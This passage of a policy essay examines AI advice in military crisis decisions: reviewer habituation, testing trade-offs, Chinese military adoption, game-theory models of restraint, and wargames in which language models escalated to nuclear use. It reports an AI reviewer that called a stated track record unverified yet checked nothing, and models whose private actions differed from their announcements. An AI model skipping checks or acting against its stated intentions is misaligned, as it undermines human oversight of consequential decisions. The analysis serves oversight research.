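A check may take almost no time because people have stopped doing it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who did 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents over about seven months. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes halved, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell in the same period. Some of this change would be justified if the AI code improved, which it may have, but the study didn't measure its quality directly. Yu and colleagues think habit is a more likely explanation, because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less.

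The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because the code spent longer in a queue. A second approval in government could likewise take hours even if the official spends only a minute reading. Keeping an approver on duty would remove most of that delay without weakening the check.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI estimates. The experts abandoned a correct first judgment after wrong AI advice about 7% of the time. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger and the experts relied more on the AI. So an agency that tests a source check only in calm conditions will probably overestimate how well it works in a crisis.

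A good track record, like a deadline, can lead a reviewer to check less. In another of Lijo's tests, the AI reviewer checked draft briefs, 30% of which contained an error. When Lijo told it the true rate, it let no errors through. When he told it that only 3% were wrong, it usually checked nothing, and errors survived in 22.5% of the briefs. In a third group, Lijo also instructed it to treat the stated record as unverified, and in 26 of 40 reviews it called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. These results concern one AI model, but a track record can mislead people too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists saw ten correct AI suggestions before any wrong ones. When the suggestions were wrong, even the very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

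The 2026 war against Iran raised the same concern about targeting. The Maven system helped choose and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*. One team reviewing them in sequence would have had 86 seconds per target, and ten teams sharing the work would have had over 14 minutes. After three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a think-tank count cited by Al-Monitor (2026). At that rate, one team would have about three to five minutes per target.

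We can't tell from these divisions how long officers really spent, and officers may have reviewed many of the targets before the war. Global Security Review calls it a misunderstanding that strikes get approval in seconds without meaningful review. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says the degree of human oversight "remains unclear". Witnesses at a September hearing told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

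On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated satellite imagery and staffing cuts as well as overreliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarized in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). CNN found that military personnel had ignored warnings about old data in the target database, according to Sgourdou (2026) in HuffPost Greece. Warnings that staff can ignore take no time, but they did not protect the school. The United States and Israel also chose when the war began, so checking the database entry for a fixed building beforehand would not have slowed their response to any attack.

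### Signs that a check has stopped working

Mitchell and colleagues list several signs that reviewers may be losing attention. The reviewers spend less time on each item while approving just as many, disagree with the AI less as its work gets more complex, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. An agency can monitor for these signs, and it can also plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

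Each measure can mislead when used alone. The time between receiving and approving an assessment may include hours in a queue, as it probably did for the code reviewers, so an agency should record how long the analyst has the sources open. A low rejection rate may mean that the AI is good, but if a careful audit finds errors in 5% of assessments and the checkers reject only 0.5%, they are catching at most a tenth of the faulty ones. Planted errors give the most direct evidence, but someone must remove them before a leader reads the assessment. Mitchell and colleagues warn that reviewers may start working to score well on the measures, and that managers may use them for surveillance.

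Agencies can also ask people to check fewer things. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both call approval fatigue a core weakness, meaning that users get used to confirmation prompts and approve them without looking. Microsoft argues for sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions to review. For a president's briefing, this would favor checking eight decisive citations properly over skimming all 40.

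Adding a safeguard doesn't always reduce errors, because people may check less carefully when they know another check exists. Suppose a second model misses 40% of errors and an analyst misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, only 8% of errors get past both. If the analyst trusts the model's approval and starts missing 60% of the errors that remain, 24% get through, which is worse than the analyst alone. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes that governments estimate such probabilities for AI in nuclear command, including the chance that operators double-check the source data. Governments would then set a maximum acceptable risk of accidental launch and judge the whole system against it, instead of assuming that a human in the loop is enough.

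### What testing costs when models change quickly

Testing a model before a crisis doesn't delay any decision, but opponents can reply that it delays the model's deployment. If a new version makes staffs faster or better informed, a government that spends months testing it may enter a crisis with a worse tool. In the Department of War strategy, Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He made his 30-day target for deploying new models a primary criterion for buying them.

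The concern that testing leaves staff with an older version for longer is reasonable, and its size can be estimated. Suppose a better version comes out every 120 days. If deployment takes 30 days, there is a 25% chance that staff will still have the older version when a crisis starts on a random day. If testing stretches deployment to 90 days, the chance is 75%. If the new version cuts ten hours of analysis to nine, the extra testing adds half an hour on average. That would rarely matter in a crisis lasting a week. The delay in deployment could matter a great deal if the new version fixed a serious weakness, such as an inability to detect a new kind of missile.

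Newer models can also be worse in important ways. In tests by Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra had a month earlier. An agency that switched without testing might get a model that is more capable but makes up more answers.

Some useful testing fits inside 30 days. An agency can be 95% confident that a model errs on fewer than 1% of tasks of one kind if it checks about 300 drafts and finds no errors, according to a standard statistical rule that Lijo uses. At GDPval's 109 minutes per draft, 20 reviewers working eight hours a day would finish in three and a half days. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take them about 3,000 drafts and 34 working days, which exceeds the 30-day target. Applying the 1% standard to ten different uses would take just as long unless the agency found more reviewers. These are minimums, since reviewers overlook some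 errors and a single failure means checking more drafts.

An agency can keep using the older version of a model for crisis assessments while staff try the new one on routine work, so testing doesn't have to leave it without a model. It can also begin testing before the public release if the developer allows it. The argument for waiving tests is weakest for missile defense and similar decisions, where testing beforehand may be the only safeguard a crew has.

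### Matching safeguards to decisions

An approved-use list should name the system and the task, as Wood and colleagues advise for rules on military AI. The times in the table are rough estimates for a well-staffed agency.

| Safeguard | When people spend the time | Delay to the decision | Decisions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before a crisis, from days to months for each model and use | None, though the staff may have an older model | All, and above all air battles and missile defense |
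| User training | Before a crisis, perhaps 20 hours per person | None | All, but never as the only safeguard |
| Approved-use list | Before a crisis | None for listed uses; possibly hours if someone needs an exception | All, if it covers likely emergencies |
| Review by a second model | Alongside | Seconds to minutes, or none if people are still reading | Most decisions with at least a few minutes to spare |
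| Separate human team | Alongside | The time to compare results, plus any time by which the team finishes later | Strategic crises and slower land grabs |
| Check of decisive sources | In line | About 5 to 30 minutes | Land grabs, strategic crises and intelligence gathered before a nuclear warning |
| Full source check | In line, unless it ends before leaders meet | About 30 minutes to 2 hours | Strategic crises |
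| Second approval | In line | Minutes if the approver is on duty; hours if not | Acts that nobody can undo, when the window allows |
| Waiting period | In line, though other checks can run during it | Its full length, however many people are available | A first strike or other major escalation in a crisis lasting days |

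## What advantage remains when a rival also uses AI advice

A two-hour source check slows an American staff by two hours. How much that delay helps China depends on how good the Chinese staff's tools are and how long that staff spends on its own checks. Opponents of limits assume that rivals will not restrict themselves to a similar degree. Public records now show that the Chinese military is trying to buy AI advice, but they contain little about how carefully Chinese officers check it.

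### What the Chinese military is buying

The most detailed evidence comes from procurement. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, published in 2023 and 2024. Some requests concern advice on strategy. The PLA wanted software that would gather news, social media and business data to predict social unrest, political tensions and natural disasters. At least one request sought help for commanders planning a response to "major international and domestic events". Most requests had small budgets and short schedules, often three to six months, which suggests the PLA was experimenting rather than buying finished systems.

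More recent requests name particular language models. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that involved models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system that could translate, extract key information, answer questions and draft documents, as McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The CIA plans to give its AI "coworkers" similar work. The security company Recorded Future (2025) describes a patent application in which a state-owned defense institute proposed using intercepted signals and reports from human sources to train a model for intelligence tasks. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives cited records in which the PLA sought servers to run such models for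 a command system, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026).

A procurement request shows that a unit wanted a system, but not that anyone built it or that a commander relied on it. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counts dozens of documents calling for DeepSeek-based tools over six months, but they come from a portal that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Classified purchases are missing. Probasco and colleagues also don't cite individual requests, which are no longer online, so outsiders can't easily check their reading. McFaul and Bresnick, who favor tighter controls on chip exports, acknowledge that such documents cannot support comprehensive claims about adoption. Still, several research groups have found the same interest in AI advice, and the PLA wrote the requests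 itself.

The PLA sees these systems partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, according to Probasco and colleagues. Making up for those weaknesses could affect the balance more than any difference between the two countries' models. Suppose American staffs produce sound plans 70% of the time and Chinese staffs 50%, and both then adopt tools that produce sound plans 95% of the time. Both sides would plan better, but the Americans would lose their 20-point lead. If the Americans banned the tools while China adopted them, they would be 25 points behind. A country with better officers therefore has reason to want limits on both sides but to fear limiting only itself.

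### What Chinese officers write about AI and command

Chinese military thinkers also argue that AI can provide a decision advantage. *Science of Military Strategy 2020*, a doctrinal text from China's National Defense University, presents machine intelligence and human-machine collaboration as ways to gain one, according to Mayer's *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025). In November 2026, People's Daily Online (2026) carried an article from the military's newspaper, PLA Daily, that called the study of how AI aids operations key to gaining an advantage in combat. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads an army engineering university, had gone further in the summer of 2026, writing that algorithms should produce optimal plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time, as Sizov (2026) reports in InternetUA.

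PLA Daily's own position is usually that humans must stay in command. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched the newspaper for articles that leave the final decision in AI-enabled operations to a human commander. The number of such articles rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share that left the final decision to a human grew from about 4.7% to 6.1%. Because PLA Daily publishes nothing without official approval, these articles are good evidence of the military's stated position but weak evidence of what happens in a headquarters.

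Human authority over decisions does not limit AI advice either. A commander can keep the final say and still act on an AI assessment that nobody has checked. *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (The Star, 2025) quotes a PLA Daily article that encouraged the use of AI to support commanders through data analysis, simulation and planning, all of which are forms of AI advice.

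Chinese writers have doubts about the advice. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that in 2026 PLA Daily called AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, a "severe threat". Yarhi-Milo has much the same fear about American presidents. The Jamestown Foundation cites Chinese military researchers who found that a compact DeepSeek model sometimes recommended overaggressive target assignments, and others who complained that tests had been too small to justify confidence. Yuan reports in *China and AI-Military Integration* that Chinese analysts still have relatively low trust in AI for nuclear command. They fear errors that nobody can explain and miscalculation by leaders with too little time. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, found in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives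 on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognize that AI could create weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

These doubts give Beijing its own reasons for caution, but they may lead it to improve the tools rather than restrict them. Some Chinese institutions that support DeepSeek want it to pass military-grade verification first, which would be a safeguard much like American testing. No public source shows whether Chinese staffs follow anything like the source check. The evidence therefore supports the claim that China is adopting AI advice, but does not show whether it checks that advice less than the United States does.

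Chinese politics may harm the AI advice China's leaders receive more than any safeguard would. By early 2026, five of the six people Xi Jinping had appointed to the Central Military Commission, China's top military body, in 2022 were gone. Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear will exaggerate their units' readiness, and that software fed with their reports will repeat the exaggerations. This would affect tools that draw on readiness, logistics or personnel records much more than tools that track ships with sensors. Lim infers the effect from officers' incentives and has not measured it, though new military regulations warn against "fabricated training results". If the inference is right, Chinese leaders could use the same model as American leaders, without any limits, and still get worse advice.

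### How long a lead lasts

American models are still ahead of Chinese ones, but estimates of the gap differ. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Chinese models trailed by 6% in performance in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, the state-run newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3% (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). A month later, Ahmed warned that export controls and other pressures could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026).

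These figures don't necessarily conflict. A 6% gap on some test is a six-month lead if leading models improve by 1% a month, but only a two-month lead if they improve by 3% a month. Neither kind of figure measures how much better the advice a president receives would be.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that American leads are too short to justify giving up safety, noting that the performance gap fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The later Bloomberg average of 10% to 15% suggests that the gap reopened or that the two measures differ, so the trend is less steady than this argument implies. With a nine-month lag, any single American improvement would stay exclusive for about nine months, but the overall lead would last as long as the lag does, because American developers could improve their models while Chinese developers caught up to today's.

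A lead of several months matters more when a capability is improving quickly. AI forecasting programs nearly caught up with professional forecasters between spring 2025 and spring 2026, so a government nine months behind during that year would probably have had noticeably worse forecasts. The next nine months of progress may add less on ordinary questions, but conditional forecasts could still improve a lot.

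Improvements also spread because developers publish them. Most Chinese laboratories release their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. A military can run such a model on an isolated network, and no supplier can take it away. American advances reach the PLA too. Recorded Future judges it very likely that the PLA has used models from Meta and OpenAI. McFaul and Bresnick mention reports that Chinese companies have trained models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation.

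Chips are harder to copy. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States restricts, for research using DeepSeek and Qwen models. But running a model for one headquarters takes far less computing power than training a new model, so chip controls will probably delay China's next models more than they hinder its use of current ones.

In a crisis, the advantage depends on which models each side's staff can use. The American lead in fielded tools is how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, plus the time China takes to field a model, minus the time the United States takes. If the lag is nine months, PLA projects take three to six months, and the Pentagon meets its 30-day target for fielding a model, the lead would be 11 to 14 months. If the lag were three months and American agencies took six months to field a model, the lead would be at most three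 months. These figures are rough because a small PLA project is not a full deployment. They support Hegseth's concern about slow adoption, but not an objection to the source check, because the check doesn't delay adoption.

### When mutual limits are worth having

A simple model can show when each government would want to limit AI advice, though its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the United States and China each choose between a strict limit, such as a ban on AI advice in strategic crises, and no limit. If both adopt the limit, each gets 0. If only one does, the unrestricted government gains b from its advantage and the restricted one loses d. Each unrestricted government also creates a risk, such as acting on a false alarm, that lowers both countries' payoffs by c. If neither adopts the limit, their advantages cancel out and each loses 2c.

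The table gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| | China adopts the limit | China has no limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States adopts the limit | 0, 0 | −(d + c), b − c |
| United States has no limit | b − c, −(d + c) | −2c, −2c |

If China adopts the limit, the United States gets b − c without one and 0 with one, so it does better without a limit when b exceeds c. If China has no limit, the United States gets −2c by matching it and −(d + c) by restricting itself, so matching is better when d exceeds c. Mutual restraint is always worth more than having no limits on either side, because 0 is greater than −2c. There are four possible cases, depending on whether b exceeds c and whether d exceeds c.

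| | d exceeds c | d is below c |
|---|---|---|
| b exceeds c | Prisoner's dilemma: each country does better without a limit whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than under mutual limits | Chicken: each wants to be the only unrestricted country, but would rather restrict itself than have no limits on either side |
| b is below c | Trust problem: each prefers to restrict itself if the other does, and to match the other if it doesn't | Restraint pays alone: each country does better with the limit whatever the other does |

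People who say that China will exploit any American limit usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. But being the only restricted country can be very harmful even if being the only unrestricted one is not worth the risk. Let b be 1, c be 2 and d be 4, which makes this a trust problem. If p is the probability that China reciprocates, the limit gives the United States −6(1 − p) on average, and having no limit gives it −p − 4(1 − p). The limit is at least as good when

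p ≥ (d − c)/(d − b) = 2/3.

If China is 80% likely to reciprocate, the United States would expect to lose 1.2 with the limit and 1.6 without it. If China is 50% likely to reciprocate, the United States would expect to lose 3 with the limit and 2.5 without it. The limit is the better choice if China is more than two-thirds likely to reciprocate.

The threshold is sensitive to the shared risk, c. If c rises to 3, the United States needs to be only one-third confident. If c falls to 1.2, it needs to be 93% confident. Once c is below 1, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of confidence would justify restraint. Two officials who agree completely about China's intentions may therefore disagree about a limit because they disagree about how dangerous unrestricted AI advice is.

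A technological lead also changes the threshold. If better American models reduced the American loss from restricting itself alone from 4 to 3, the United States would need to be only 50% confident. China, with weaker models, might lose 6 by restricting itself alone and would need to be 80% confident. The country that is ahead therefore risks less by accepting a limit, but it may have trouble persuading the country that is behind to accept one. This is a problem for the argument that the United States must avoid limits because it is ahead.

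On current evidence, an American official would have little reason to think there is a two-thirds chance that China would match a strict limit on AI advice. China's military press defends human command but encourages officers to use AI for analysis and planning, and in July Xi called for wider military use of AI, according to Sizov. Verification, if it proves feasible, might increase American confidence that China would match the limit.

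### Published arguments about racing

Scholars have analyzed similar choices in the race to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every task. Skeptics of a pause think the race is a prisoner's dilemma, or close to one, because each state has an incentive to continue even if all would be better off stopping together. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this view and quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a unilateral pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

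Roussel and colleagues argue that other outcomes are possible. They model a frontrunner and a laggard that can each pause or race, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on the gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, uncertainty about whether anyone can build the technology, and how bad a catastrophe would be. If leaders consider a catastrophe mild enough relative to losing, both race. As leaders come to see a catastrophe as worse, the race can become a trust problem and eventually a situation in which both prefer to pause. In some cases, the frontrunner pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. In the simpler model above, where the two countries are identical, only a game of chicken can end with one restrained and the other unrestricted, and either could be the restrained one.

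According to Roussel and colleagues, two states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. Abiri thinks a close race makes it pointless to give up safeguards. They disagree about how much a small lead is worth. If the first country to build superintelligence wins for good, a one-month lead could be decisive. AI advice offers no permanent victory. A staff that gets better forecasts in March may have lost its edge by December, and the edge will have mattered only if the outcome of a crisis in between depended on it. The narrow gap between American and Chinese models is therefore a weaker reason to drop limits on advice than to race for superintelligence.

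Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust problem and would defeat its own purpose. They start from the racers' assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system powerful enough to defeat other countries' militaries could also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and whoever did control it could dominate their own country. States that understood this would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to.

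This reasoning doesn't apply easily to AI advice. China is very unlikely to risk a war to stop American analysts from summarizing reports faster. Katzke and Futerman note that if military capability improved gradually, other states could keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Most gains from AI advice are probably gradual, so both the potential advantage and the danger are smaller. Anyone who applies their conclusion to presidential briefings needs separate evidence that unrestricted advice is dangerous. Opponents of limits also need separate evidence if they claim that adopting AI advice is as urgent as winning a race to superintelligence.

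### Matching a rival without copying its rules

Opponents can rightly reply that AI advice is worth having even when nobody gets ahead. If AI tools cut an American staff's planning time from ten hours to six and a Chinese staff's from eight to four, the Americans stay two hours behind, but without the tools they would be six hours behind. In the model, this added delay is part of the loss d, and it explains why a government may refuse a one-sided ban even if it would gladly accept a ban on both sides.

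The Americans can match China's use of AI without copying its policy on safeguards. If a source check takes an hour, the American staff finishes in seven hours instead of six and keeps three of the four hours that AI saved. It is then three hours behind the Chinese staff instead of two. Whether that extra hour matters depends on how soon the decision must be made.

The model can include such partial limits. Suppose a safeguard gives up a share s of what a strict limit would give up and removes a share t of the risk that the country's own AI advice adds. If the rival has no limits at all, the safeguard is worth having when

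tc > sd.

With c at 2 and d at 4, a safeguard that is worthwhile whatever China does must remove a share of the added risk more than twice as large as the share of the advantage it gives up. A check that gives up 10% of the advantage and removes 30% of the risk would lose 0.4 in advantage and avoid 0.6 in risk, so the United States should keep it even if China never reciprocates. A ban would lose the full advantage of 4 and avoid the full added risk of 2. The two-thirds threshold is therefore a test for strict limits, and an official who applied it to every safeguard would reject some that are worthwhile even without reciprocation.

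### Gains that both sides can keep

Some benefits of AI advice, such as extra time for diplomacy, don't depend on being ahead of a rival. If these benefits are worth e to each user, whatever its rival does, then having no limit is worth e more than before, and the confidence needed to justify a strict limit becomes (d + e − c)/(d − b). With the earlier numbers and e at 0.5, that confidence rises from 67% to 83%. If e were greater than 2c, both countries would be better off if neither had limits than if both had strict ones.

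This argument against a ban is better than the comparison with China because it would hold even if China banned AI advice. The argument is weaker against a safeguard, because a safeguard removes only part of the benefit and may also add to it by making the advice more accurate.

Fewer errors can also benefit both sides. Suppose each government has a 10% chance of mistaking the other's defensive move for preparation to attack. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 19%. If AI advice halves each government's error rate, that chance falls to just under 10%. Both countries are safer, though neither has gained an advantage over the other. The improvement would be smaller if both relied on related models that tended to make the same mistakes.

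In the model, shared benefits like this reduce c. If unrestricted AI advice prevented more dangerous mistakes than it caused, c would be negative, and both countries would do better without the limit. A government that wanted safer crises would then have reason to hope its rival's AI advice was good.

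## What unrestricted AI advice may cost in crisis stability

The last premise of the argument against limits is that a state loses more by limiting AI advice than it gains in safety. Whether this is true depends heavily on how much shared risk unrestricted advice creates. Advocates of restraint think the risk is large. They describe several ways AI advice could push governments toward war and cite experiments in which AI models escalated readily. Others expect AI advice to make crises safer.

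### How fear of attack grows

A government may attack mainly because it fears being attacked. A rival that knows this has more to fear and more reason to strike first. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, analyzed this "multiplier" effect and asked whether it could trap two rational players who both understood their situation.

A simple calculation shows how the fears add up. Suppose each of two governments has a 5% chance of attacking in a crisis for reasons other than fear of the rival, including mistakes. Suppose also that each percentage point of danger it sees in the rival adds half a point to its own chance of attacking. If both judge the danger correctly, the chance p that each attacks is 5% plus half of p, which makes p 10%. More generally,

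p = a/(1 − k),

where a is the chance of attacking for other reasons and k is how strongly each government reacts to danger. If k rises from 0.5 to 0.8, p rises from 10% to 25%, although neither government has become more hostile.

A false alarm from an AI system raises a, and a planning tool that makes a first strike look more effective raises k. One side's mistakes also make both sides more likely to attack. If faulty American software doubles the American a from 5% to 10% while k stays at 0.5, the chance that the United States attacks rises from 10% to about 17%. The chance that China attacks rises from 10% to about 13%, because China has more reason to fear an attack.

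The source check could lower a by catching invented evidence, but it would not change k, because a war plan based on genuine sources can still make striking first more attractive.

### Faster defeat and less time to think

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who co-wrote the West Point study of automation bias, has argued that fighting at machine speed can hasten defeat as well as victory. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, he thinks fear of a quick defeat could lead nuclear-armed states to automate a first strike. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) adds that leaders might take the less extreme steps of planning to launch on warning or authorizing lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons.

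A government that expects to hold out for a month in a conventional war can watch events for weeks before deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. If AI-coordinated strikes could cut it off from its forces in two days, it would have to decide almost at once or give orders in advance. Either way, it would have less chance to discover that the war began by mistake.

This is a weaker argument for limiting AI advice than it first appears. Horowitz developed it for autonomous weapons, as GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* shows. The speed comes mostly from weapons, targeting and battle management, and checking a president's briefing would not slow any of them. A limit that did slow them would affect decisions where delay can lose a battle. Horowitz also notes that countries' plans for nuclear use already account for possible conventional defeat, so a faster defeat might change less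 than people fear. He is less confident about countries whose nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, because a conventional attack on those systems also puts the nuclear forces at risk.

AI advice can still shorten deliberation if each side believes the other can act faster. If American leaders learn that a Chinese staff can now plan in four hours instead of eight, they may feel they must respond within four, even if Beijing intends to take a week. Horowitz, drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, warns that people under time pressure rely more on quick judgments and less on deliberate reasoning.

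### Errors that both sides share

If American and Chinese staffs rely on similar models, both may misjudge the same event in the same way. Suppose each side's model has a 10% chance, in any given crisis, of wrongly advising that a limited strike will not provoke retaliation. If the errors are independent, both models will be wrong in 1% of crises and at least one will be wrong in 19%. If the models always fail together, both figures are 10%.

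Whether shared errors are more dangerous than independent ones therefore depends on how wars start. If one cautious government can stop an escalation, shared errors are much more dangerous, because they make it more likely that neither government is cautious. But they are safer if a single mistaken strike is enough to start a war, because fewer crises involve a mistake.

The closest evidence is about how similar different models' choices are. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. In the scenarios about escalation, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. The two most similar models, DeepSeek and GLM, are both Chinese. ERNIE is also Chinese, but it chose nuclear threats or nuclear use least often of the eight.

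These differences make it less likely that every model would push its users in the same direction. But two models with different overall habits can still misjudge the same crisis, and the benchmark had no correct answers, so it could not reveal mistakes. When asked whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, each model chose against it in at least 99% of its answers. A staff that asked another company's model for a second opinion on that question would learn very little from its agreement.

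### A crisis game with human players

Early claims that AI would cause rapid escalation rested on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and wargames meant to illustrate the problem, according to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. The think tank tested these claims in two tabletop exercises in early 2023. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, led a fictional Green State in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State, over one of Green's allies.

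The organizers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same information about everything except the rival's AI. One group knew how capable that AI was, while the other knew that the rival had AI but not how far its government relied on it. Purple State followed a script that began with a standoff. It then attacked the ally's bases and killed four Green military advisers, and finally struck Green's airfields, satellites and early-warning radars.

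In the first round, the groups did not differ significantly in which tools they used, how hard they pressed, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. But in the last round, the players who knew less about the rival's AI chose significantly stronger conventional attacks. They reasoned that a forceful response might end the fighting and make up for what they did not know. These players had wanted more diplomatic contact at the start, partly to find out how the rival used AI.

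The result is consistent with the Carnegie workshop, where a rival's use of AI made its intentions harder to read. It suggests that secrecy about AI can be dangerous even if the AI works well. Some players also worried that cutting a rival's communications would leave its models with old information, so they would give worse advice. A system that works well in peacetime could therefore become less reliable once an attack begins.

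However, the games are weak evidence that AI is harmless in a crisis. If the share of players making some choice rose from 30% to 60%, a statistical test with about 15 players in each group would miss the increase more than half the time. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so CSIS could not compare crises with and without it. And since the players received no AI advice, the games did not test how such advice affects the people who receive it.

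### Models in the role of a leader

In a 2024 experiment, Rivera and colleagues let language models make the decisions for eight simulated countries during a 14-day crisis. The models chose from 27 options that ranged from negotiation to starting a war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five models escalated at first, even when the simulation began in peace, and that their decisions followed no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base escalated most, but it was the only model not trained with human feedback, so it is a poor guide to the behavior of models a government would use.

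In February 2026, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* tested three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games as leaders of two opposing nuclear-armed states. Each turn, both sides assessed the opponent, forecast its next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more severe than the one chosen, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was an accident.

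Nine games had no deadline and 12 had one. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained. It lost all four games against other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances (17%), counting both sides of a game against itself. With a deadline, it used them in every appearance and won six of eight games. The change is striking, but the sample is small.

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but two of its games ended in one because accidents escalated its lesser choices. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, and in the other a campaign of nuclear strikes that it described as controlled and limited to military targets. Gemini chose all-out war once, and Claude never did. But no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

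At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, but most turns did not involve one. News coverage made the results sound worse than they were. Even AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), which is skeptical of such experiments, repeats the claim that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time.

We also can't be sure that the deadlines caused GPT-5.2's change. Payne built them into particular scenarios, including one about a regime's survival and another about fear of a first strike, so those threats may have caused it instead. The rules also rewarded escalation, since the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. A model trying to win therefore had good reason to escalate before time ran out. Kennedy faced no such rule in 1962, when he got the missiles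 out of Cuba without bombing them.

The models' forecasts are more relevant to AI advice than their victories. In the game about regime survival, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would make an all-out conventional effort on the last turn, because GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out. GPT-5.2 chose nuclear strikes. An AI adviser could make the same mistake by assuming that a rival who has always held back will do so again, even though the rival's situation has changed. Human analysts also make this mistake, so an agency would need to know whether they or the AI make it more often.

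Games in which a model plays a leader can show how the model reasons when it is losing and whether a deadline changes its choices, but not what a president would do with its advice. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of crises and the president follows one in ten of those recommendations. The president would then make threats on the model's advice in 2% of crises, and might have made some of them anyway. Measuring the effect of the advice would require people to play the same crises with and without it, and Payne's games had no human players. Newer models have also replaced all three he tested, so an agency would have to repeat the experiment on the model it plans to use.

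### Models in the role of an adviser

Jensen and colleagues came closer to testing advice, because they asked models to recommend a response rather than act as the leader. Four of the seven researchers work for Scale AI, which sells such systems to the military. The models, including GPT-5.2, recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of their answers about escalation, and either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23%, depending on the model. Telling GPT-5.2 that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised its rate by only 4.2 percentage points.

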